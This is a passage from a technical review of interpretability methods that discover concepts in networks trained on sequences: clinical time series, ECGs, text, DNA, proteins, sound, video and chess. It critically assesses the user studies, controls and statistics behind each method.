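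Little direct evidence shows whether people find concepts from signals coherent. Holzapfel and colleagues judged their concepts by eye, and both *CENDRe* and *C-SHAP for time series* leave user studies to future work. An odd-one-out test would be easy to run with cardiologists, using five recordings of one concept and one of another. The odd recording should be similar to the others in amplitude and noise level, or the cardiologists could pick it out without noticing the concept.

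### What four clinicians thought of the labels

Yeo and colleagues came closest to testing concept names. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of TI-SAE's labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). They saw the same variables, odds ratios and example patients as the language model. Their mean ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40. Of the 120 ratings, 94 were 4 or 5 and none was 1.

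The clinicians agreed less about individual labels. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of raters. These values are low partly because nearly all the ratings were high, which leaves little variation to agree on. Six labels got a 2 from at least one clinician. The clinicians often objected that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock caused by a failing heart), when the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

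These ratings show that clinicians mostly accept the names, but not that they would have chosen the same names themselves. Testing that would require the clinicians to name the concepts before seeing any labels. The study also did not swap labels between similar concepts as a control, so it is unclear how highly clinicians would rate a plausible but wrong label.

### How much of the advantage was in the wording

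Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the concepts improve written explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two short explanations of each prediction, both times with access to the patient's full table of measurements. For one it also received TI-SAE's five most important concepts with their labels, and for the other the 75 most important measurements according to an attribution method. GPT-4o and the four clinicians then compared the explanations for 50 patients. The table shows the results for integrated gradients as the attribution method, with the clinicians' votes combined by majority.

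| Which explanation is better at... | Clinicians: TI-SAE / attribution / tie | GPT-4o: TI-SAE / attribution / tie |
|---|---|---|
| identifying clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| helping to decide what to do next | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| reflecting the analysis it was based on | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The first criterion favours TI-SAE because it rewards grouping related variables over listing separate abnormalities. The clinicians may also simply have liked TI-SAE's style, since they disagreed about which patients had the better TI-SAE explanations. When two clinicians both chose a winner on this criterion, they agreed 68% of the time. Given how often each preferred TI-SAE overall, they would have agreed about 64% of the time if their choices had been unrelated.

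Another experiment changed the writing model's input, with GPT-4o as the only judge. The table again compares the results for identifying clinical concepts with those of integrated gradients.

| TI-SAE's input | Attribution method's input | TI-SAE wins / losses / ties |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with labels | Single measurements | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Concepts without labels | Single measurements | 24 / 23 / 3 |
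| Concepts without labels, but with a summary of each concept across patients | Single measurements | 31 / 19 / 0 |
| Standard | Measurements grouped by organ system, without names | 27 / 21 / 2 |
| Standard | Measurements that a language model had grouped and described for that patient | 11 / 39 / 0 |

Without the labels, TI-SAE's advantage nearly disappeared. With only 50 patients, some of that drop could be due to chance, as could the 31–19 and 27–21 results. But it is hard to dismiss the last row, where the attribution method also got concept descriptions from a language model and won easily. Yeo and colleagues accept that much of the advantage came from the labels, but add that only a dictionary shared across patients could have provided the evidence for them. That is a fair point about how the labels were made, but it doesn't show that they describe the network.

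A fluent label is persuasive because it reminds readers of what they know about the condition. "Acute kidney injury" suggests causes, a typical course and a treatment, while the concept itself consists of a few variable weights, a direction in the activations and some time windows. Clinicians naturally check the label against their medical knowledge, so they will accept a sensible label even if the network is instead responding to how often staff measured urine output.

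The writing model can fill the gaps in the same way, because its training covered enough medicine for it to write a good explanation from the measurements alone. For one patient with a 64.6% predicted risk of death, Yeo and colleagues give two explanations, one based on the network's attention weights and one on TI-SAE. Both mention low temperature, reduced consciousness, ventilation, drugs to support blood pressure, low urine output and a heart-rhythm drug. The TI-SAE version differs mainly in grouping them into "five converging critical illness patterns".

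Even the faithfulness question in this study covered only whether the text matched the analysis it was based on, not whether that analysis matched the network. A useful control would be to give the writing model another patient's concepts and see whether readers notice.

### Classifying new signals with examples or prototypes

Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Example or Prototype?*, tested whether concepts help people do something. They recruited 75 students and research staff who worked on safety-critical applications. Each participant classified 15 heartbeats from ECG200 as normal or ischaemic (a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood) and 15 noisy artificial sensor signals into two classes. As a guide, participants saw two concepts for each class, produced by one of three methods:

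- Explanation by example clusters the activations of a convolutional network's last convolutional layer and shows the real recording closest to each cluster's centre.
- Model-specific prototypes come from a classifier that learns typical curves during training and makes predictions by comparing new signals with them. This method replaces the original network instead of explaining it.
- Model-agnostic prototypes, the team's own method, come from a separate autoencoder that learns to rebuild the signals while preserving the original network's predictions. The method clusters the autoencoder's compressed signals and turns each cluster's centre back into a curve.

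The analysis counted only each person's first survey and excluded anyone with fewer than 15 of 30 answers correct. This left 73 people and 2,190 answers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method | ECG200 | Artificial signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic prototypes | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Explanation by example | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Model-specific prototypes | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

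Obermair and colleagues report that the 95% confidence intervals of the three methods do not overlap, but these intervals seem too narrow. The subgroup results imply that about 27 people saw the model-agnostic prototypes and 23 saw each of the other types. With those numbers, the intervals would overlap slightly, at roughly 76.5–82.1% for the model-agnostic prototypes and 70.5–77.1% for the examples. Even these may still be too narrow, because they treat each person's 30 answers as independent. The new method probably helped more, but its lead is uncertain.

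Practice mattered about as much as the method. People who completed further surveys improved by 6.8% on the heartbeats and 5.1% on the artificial signals. The researchers also compared people with machine-learning experience (developers) and without it (users). On the artificial signals, users did slightly better with examples (80.0%) than with model-agnostic prototypes (78.5%), while developers did better with the prototypes. Obermair and colleagues conclude that explanations should suit their audience, which is sensible, but a difference of 1.5 points among so few people is weak evidence for it.

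The study shows that people can use concepts to classify unfamiliar signals, which preferences or ratings can't show, but it doesn't establish that they understood the network. The paper's formula counts an answer as correct if it matches the network's prediction, and on ECG200 the network was right 84% of the time. Someone who learned to recognise ischaemic heartbeats would therefore score well without knowing anything about the network. The most successful concepts also came from an autoencoder that never received the network's activations. A control group that saw randomly chosen recordings from each class would show how much the concepts help beyond ordinary examples.

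Recordings that the network gets wrong would be a better test of whether people understand it. For the heartbeat network, cardiologists could study the concepts and then predict the network's output on a mix of beats it classified correctly and beats it got wrong. One group would see the concepts with their names, another the same concepts with the names shuffled, and a third only attribution maps. If the first two groups predicted equally well, the names would not be helping. To test whether concepts help people correct the network, the cardiologists could also choose a concept for it to ignore, and the analyst could measure whether removing that concept reduces errors on patients from another hospital.

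## Concept discovery in text, DNA, sound, video and game play

Cardiologists can judge whether a concept looks sensible, but no catalogue lists the patterns that a heartbeat network should have learned. Some other sequences allow better checks against outside evidence. Software can label the parts of speech in a text, biologists have spent decades recording what stretches of DNA and protein do, and chess puzzles can test whether a player has learned a new idea. These sequences also need to be divided into different units, from single letters to whole lines of play.

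### Text: linking neighbouring tokens

Concept discovery in a language model usually works on the activations at one token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token alone, without information about which tokens came from the same sentence. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains a common complaint about these autoencoders, that many of their features respond to surface details, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence, and few respond to what a passage is about.

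Their method, T-SAE, is based on the assumption that the topic of a text changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word. (Liu and Xie's TSAE, the autoencoder for forecasting models, is a different method.) T-SAE reserves 20% of its dictionary for slowly changing, high-level features. It is trained to reconstruct each activation both from these features alone and from the whole dictionary.

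A contrastive loss makes the high-level features slow. Let $z_i$ be their strengths at one token of text $i$, and $z'_i$ their strengths at the token before. For a batch of $N$ texts, half of the loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum_i \log\frac{\exp s(z_i,z'_i)}{\sum_j \exp s(z_i,z'_j)},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. The other half compares the same tokens in the opposite direction. Suppose there are two texts, and each token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the neighbour in the other text. This half of the loss is then 0.37. If the high-level features were the same everywhere, every similarity would be 1 and this half would rise to 0.69. A simple penalty on change would be zero in that case, so the comparison with other texts stops the features from becoming constant.

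The table shows the results on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka autoencoder has the same two-part dictionary but no contrastive loss. "Change" is the largest jump in a feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the jump in the activations, so a lower value means the feature changes more slowly.

| | T-SAE | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 75% | 75% | 76% |
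| Change, high-level features | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Change, low-level features | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Change, all features | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Score of written descriptions | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The dictionary as a whole changes about as fast as the others. The contrastive loss seems mainly to have separated slow features from fast ones, which is still useful because an analyst following the topic of a long text can ignore the fast ones.

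Bhalla and colleagues checked T-SAE against exam questions with known subjects. Small classifiers given only a few features predicted a question's subject better with T-SAE features than with those from the other autoencoders, and predicted parts of speech about equally well. The classifiers using T-SAE features were also better at identifying which question a token came from, but this is less surprising because the contrastive loss rewards features that distinguish one text from another.

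The distance between the paired tokens affects which concepts are found. On the smaller model Pythia-160M, pairing each token with a random one from the preceding two dozen or so, instead of its direct neighbour, raised accuracy on identifying the question by 11 percentage points and lowered it on parts of speech by 10. Someone using this loss on long ECGs would face the same trade-off. The slow features might also simply identify the patient or the recording machine, because that is an easy way to tell recordings apart. Drawing the contrasting stretches from the same patient should reduce this risk.

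T-SAE also helped reveal a length difference in a dataset of paired chatbot responses, in which raters had chosen the less harmful response from each pair. Features for violence and crime were more active in the rejected responses, as expected, but so were features for transition words and formal language. This led Bhalla and colleagues to compare lengths, and they found that rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. A model trained on these choices might therefore learn to prefer short answers.

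In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Anthropic has also trained its language model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and reports that plain-language methods make unsafe behaviour easier to detect.

### Recurrent networks: chunks in the hidden state

A recurrent network keeps its memory in a hidden state, which it updates at every step. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) looks for recurring runs of hidden states and calls them chunks, psychologists' term for groups of items that people remember as a unit.

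The simplest experiment tests the method on a planted pattern. A network with 12 hidden units learned to predict the next letter in a sequence where ABCD kept recurring, separated by runs of one to 20 Es. The method sorts each unit's activation into a few numbered levels, so every hidden state becomes a string of 12 digits. In the published example, the state for the letter A is 221103343111. The method then merges strings that often follow one another, as a tokeniser merges common pairs of letters, and repeats this to build longer chunks.

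A look-up table from these strings to letters identified the current letter perfectly on test data. This is a weak result, because the network computes its state directly from the current letter, so the letter could probably be read from even an untrained network's state. The table itself is more informative. In the published sample, A, B, C and D have one string each but E has 12, presumably because the network has different states for different positions in a run of Es.

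Wu and colleagues also compared trained and untrained networks on a sequence with the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, in which the letters after CD depend on what came before it. Over ten runs, trained networks had more distinct states and more recurring chunks. Training therefore seems to separate contexts that look alike. But the method found more chunks than there were words, and Wu and colleagues accept that this may be partly an artefact of using too many clusters.

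To test whether the states cause the predictions, the researchers replaced one state with another ("grafting"). In the first test, they also changed the input letter. Since B is always followed by C in that sequence, the new letter alone could have produced the new prediction. In a second test, which avoids this problem, a network that had learned ABCD, GHI and JKLMN had to learn the new word ABCDLMN. Whenever D appeared, the researchers inserted a state that normally leads to L. This network predicted the new sequence more accurately than an untouched one, while replacing the input letter instead did not help. The hidden state therefore influences the prediction. However, the researchers chose a state that they knew would give the right answer, so the test doesn't show that the network can recombine chunks by itself.

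Sorting every unit into levels would take too long for LLaMA-3, which has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. For this model, the method learns 2,000 directions $d_k$ per layer by minimising

$$-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k \cos(d_k,x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the activation at token $m$. This is essentially k-means with cosine similarity, so each token again belongs to one concept. Some directions from the text of Jane Austen's *Emma* matched parts of speech closely, such as possessive nouns. In the tenth layer, though, the cosine between a token's activation and its best direction was typically only about 0.5, so the dictionary is a loose description of that layer.

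### DNA: clustering the important stretches

DNA can be written as a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors help control genes by binding to short patterns of letters, known as motifs. Biologists train convolutional networks to predict where a given protein binds, then try to find out which motifs the networks have learned.

Networks often spread one motif over several filters, so reading a motif from each first-layer filter tends to produce partial duplicates. In *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) start from attribution maps instead, because these combine the effects of all the filters. Implet later used a similar approach for time series.

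TF-MoDISco uses an importance score for every letter in the sequence, and preferably also a hypothetical score for each of the three letters that could have been there instead. Suppose the gradient at one position is 0.8 for G, 0.6 for A and negative for C and T (invented values). If the sequence has a G there, an ordinary importance map shows only the 0.8. The hypothetical scores also show that an A would have worked nearly as well, which is useful because many motifs allow more than one letter at a position.

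The method next adds up the scores in a sliding window and keeps windows with unusually high or low totals. It can set the threshold using a null model, built from scores on shuffled DNA that preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. But if fewer than 3% of windows pass, the software by default relaxes the threshold until 3% do. A network that had learned nothing could therefore still yield candidates, so an analyst should check how many windows passed before the adjustment.

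When a network makes several predictions, TF-MoDISco first separates the remaining stretches by which predictions they raise or lower. It then compares the stretches in both orientations, because a motif can lie on either DNA strand. A quick comparison finds up to 500 similar stretches for each one, and a slower comparison then measures their similarity more precisely.

Shrikumar and colleagues explain with three lists of scores why they stopped using correlation for the slower step:

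- $a=(-1,-1,-2,4,-1,-1,-1)$
- $b=(0,0,0,4,0,0,0)$
- $c=(-1,-1,-2,0,-1,-1,-1)$

List $a$ agrees with $b$ at only one position and with $c$ at six. Yet its correlation is 0.98 with $b$ and 0.87 with $c$, because one large value dominates. The replacement, continuous Jaccard similarity, divides the shared amount by the total amount:

$$J(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(x_i y_i)\,\min(|x_i|,|y_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|,|y_i|)}.$$

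This gives 4/11, or 0.36, for $a$ and $b$, and 7/11, or 0.64, for $a$ and $c$. The same problem could arise with heartbeats, where one tall spike can hide differences in the signal around it.

After clustering, biologists can look up the resulting motifs. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses the matching program TOMTOM to compare motifs from TF-MoDISco and other methods with JASPAR, a database of known motifs. It also counts how many discovered motifs match the same known one, which measures how often a method splits a concept. Its list of relevant motifs contains only database matches that at least one of the compared methods found and that the literature supports, so the comparison does not penalize any method for a real motif that all of them missed.

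### Proteins: thousands of features against a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing ones. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2, with six layers of 320 neurons. Each autoencoder takes the activations at one amino acid as input and has a dictionary of 10,240 features.

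They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have reviewed the annotations of each protein, such as where it binds a metal or where a functional region (a domain) begins and ends. The comparison covered 433 concepts and 50,000 proteins. A feature matches a concept if its F1 score is above 0.5 on two separate halves of the proteins. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the feature's activations that fall inside the concept, with recall, the share of the concept that the feature finds:

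$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Recall needs an adjustment because features are often narrower than annotations. One feature activates at two particular positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains, so its F1 score would be 0.02 without the adjustment. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the feature activates anywhere inside it, which raises recall and the F1 score to 1. This is reasonable for finding domains, but a high score doesn't mean the feature marks the whole domain.

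| | Sparse autoencoder | Single neurons | Autoencoder on shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features or neurons matching a concept, best layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The first row exaggerates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder's dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the layer has neurons. The 2,548 features are 25% of the dictionary, while the 46 neurons are 14% of the layer. The autoencoder is still far ahead in the number of different concepts, which is a fairer measure.

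The last column reports a strong null control. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched a biological concept, even though 10,240 features and 433 concepts give more than four million pairs that could match by chance. Hundreds of features did respond to single types of amino acid, much as Heap and colleagues found single-word features in random language models. Matching features to a database of complex concepts can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones, which general description scores could not do.

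This check has other advantages over asking people whether a concept looks right. ESM-2 learned from sequences without annotations, so it could not have copied the labels. The annotations give exact positions, and there are enough of them to test every match on new proteins. However, they aren't fully independent evidence, because curators assign many domains by comparing sequences with known patterns, and the autoencoder may have found the same patterns.

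Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. For example, one feature marks a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. It was strongly active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot does not list the motif, but InterPro, a second database, does. Researchers can also test a proposed binding site in a laboratory, but there is no real equivalent test for a concept from hospital records.

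Researchers can check features only against known biology, though. Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of the features across all layers, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one specialised database had only about 350 curated motifs in 2025. An unmatched feature may therefore reflect new biology or noise. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, 2025) treats such features as hypotheses when they help predict a protein's properties. Network size also matters. Yang, Yang and Parsan found in *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction* that autoencoders captured significantly more biological concepts in a much larger version of ESM-2.

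A database match also doesn't show that the network uses a feature. Simon and Zou tested this for three features that respond to glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. They raised the features at one glycine and left the rest of the sequence alone. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, to avoid the problem in the Chronos ablations. ESM-2 then gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. Features that respond to any glycine affected only the position where the researchers changed them. The test covers one simple pattern, but it shows that a feature can carry information about spacing.

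### Sound: spectra that people can listen to

*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh et al., 2022) adapts non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to networks that classify sounds. The method starts with spectrograms, tables that give the strength of each frequency in each short time window. NMF learns a dictionary $W$ of recurring spectra from the spectrograms of many training sounds. One entry might be the spectrum of an engine's hum, and another the broad spectrum of a dog's bark.

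A small network, the interpreter, takes the classifier's hidden activations as input and outputs a table $H$ of each spectrum's strength at each moment. It is trained so that $WH$, where $W$ contains the spectra, resembles the sound's spectrogram and $H$, pooled over time, reproduces the classifier's prediction. To explain a prediction, the method keeps the spectra that contributed most and converts them back into audio.

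Time appears only in $H$. Each spectrum describes one moment, so a rising whistle has to be represented by a series of entries that become active one after another. Pooling then discards most of the order, so it would be hard to express in the explanation that a sound matters only when it follows another.

Listening provides an outside check on the explanation, and it suits people better than reading curves. For example, an analyst can mix a bark with rain and hear whether the explanation for "dog" keeps the bark and drops the rain. But the dictionary comes from the sounds rather than the classifier's activations, so, as with TimeSAE, the network may not represent an entry as a unit even if the explanation sounds convincing.

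### Video: regions that persist over time

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduced Video Transformer Concept Discovery, which stays closer to ACE. The method divides a video into tubelets, regions that continue through several frames, such as a hand moving towards a cup. It finds them by running SLIC, the algorithm ACE uses to segment images, on the transformer's activations across space and time. This addresses Vielhaben and colleagues' objection that ACE's segmentation ignores the network. Because the activations come from the complete video, the method also doesn't need to resize a tubelet or surround it with grey.

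A variant of NMF then groups tubelets from many videos into concepts. To measure each concept's importance, the method removes random sets of concepts from many parts of the transformer at once and records how much performance falls. Repeating this with different sets gives each concept a score. Removing several concepts together makes it less likely that redundant concepts will mask each other's effects.

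Since a tubelet covers several frames, a concept can follow an object or event over time. Kowal and colleagues looked for concepts that mark the same regions of the same videos in differently trained networks. They found some, including concepts for individual objects in networks not designed to separate objects. They also used the concepts to outline objects in video, which can be checked against outlines drawn by people. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than a match with those outlines, because it may come partly from the videos, as it did from the clinical records with TI-SAE. Large moving objects are easy to separate from their surroundings, so an untrained transformer would be a useful comparison.

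### Chess: teaching a network's plans to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that top players did not yet know.

A plan in chess takes several moves, so the piece here is a line of play. The method compares the line that AlphaZero prefers with worse lines from the same search, and looks for a direction along which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

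$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations in the preferred and the worse line. Minimising the sum of absolute values, $\|v\|_1$, keeps most entries of $v$ at zero. (As printed, a $v$ of all zeros would be the best solution, so the actual computation must require some margin between the lines.) When the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

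The method does not group anything. Each set of lines produces its own direction, and Schut and colleagues then discard most of them. They start only from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength choose different moves, so that the ideas are ones it learned late in training. Two filters follow:

- The concept has to be teachable. The researchers pick positions that illustrate it and train an earlier version of AlphaZero on the stronger version's moves there. They then test the student on new positions for the same concept, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
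- The concept has to be new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. A concept passes if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct it better than directions from human games, however many directions they use. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% pass both filters. The second filter measures novelty only indirectly, because an idea that players know well but rarely get to use could also pass it.

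Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then took part. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
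|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

These percentages correspond to 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All four players improved, and a difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance if both sets of puzzles were equally hard. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have controlled for this.

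The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions before the final test, although the researchers had used this control for the student network. The players may therefore have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as caring less about material and more about active pieces, rather than the particular concepts. Knowing that the answers came from AlphaZero may have been enough to make them consider stranger moves.

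The players' comments suggest that they understood some of the plans. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately, but the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing the calculations, and had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Provoking a pawn in this way is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues suggest that combining it with the sacrifice may be new.

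### What remained of the image procedure

| Sequence | Piece | Grouping | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Activations at a token, paired with an earlier one | Sparse autoencoder with slow and fast features | Subjects and parts of speech |
| Letters in a recurrent network | Hidden state at one step | Merging states that often follow each other | Patterns planted in the training data |
| DNA | Stretch with high importance scores | Clustering | Databases of known motifs |
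| Protein | Activations at one amino acid | Sparse autoencoder | Expert annotations, then experiments |
| Sound | Spectrum of a short time window | NMF | Listening to known mixtures |
| Video | Region that persists over several frames | Variant of NMF | Outlines drawn by people |
| Chess | Preferred line of play and its alternatives | None | Whether a network or a player can learn it |

Grouping is the part of ACE that carried over best. Every method except the one for chess clusters or factorises the pieces, with algorithms that would also work on images. SLIC is used only for video, where it runs on activations instead of colours. None of the seven methods uses resizing or padding, the steps that would damage a heartbeat most, because they all take their activations or scores from the full sequence.

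None of the methods kept the TCAV score. Those for text, recurrent networks and proteins change the activations and observe the output. The video method removes concepts, and the sound method uses the weights that reproduce the prediction. TF-MoDISco measures importance before it looks for patterns, so the steps need not follow ACE's order.

The final check used in the protein studies could also be applied to the heartbeat network. In some ECG collections, experts have marked where each wave begins and ends. An analyst could calculate a concept's precision at every time step and its recall for every wave, confirm the matches on new patients, and repeat the process on a network with shuffled weights. This would show how many familiar concepts the method can find, but it would not identify concepts that cardiologists have never described.
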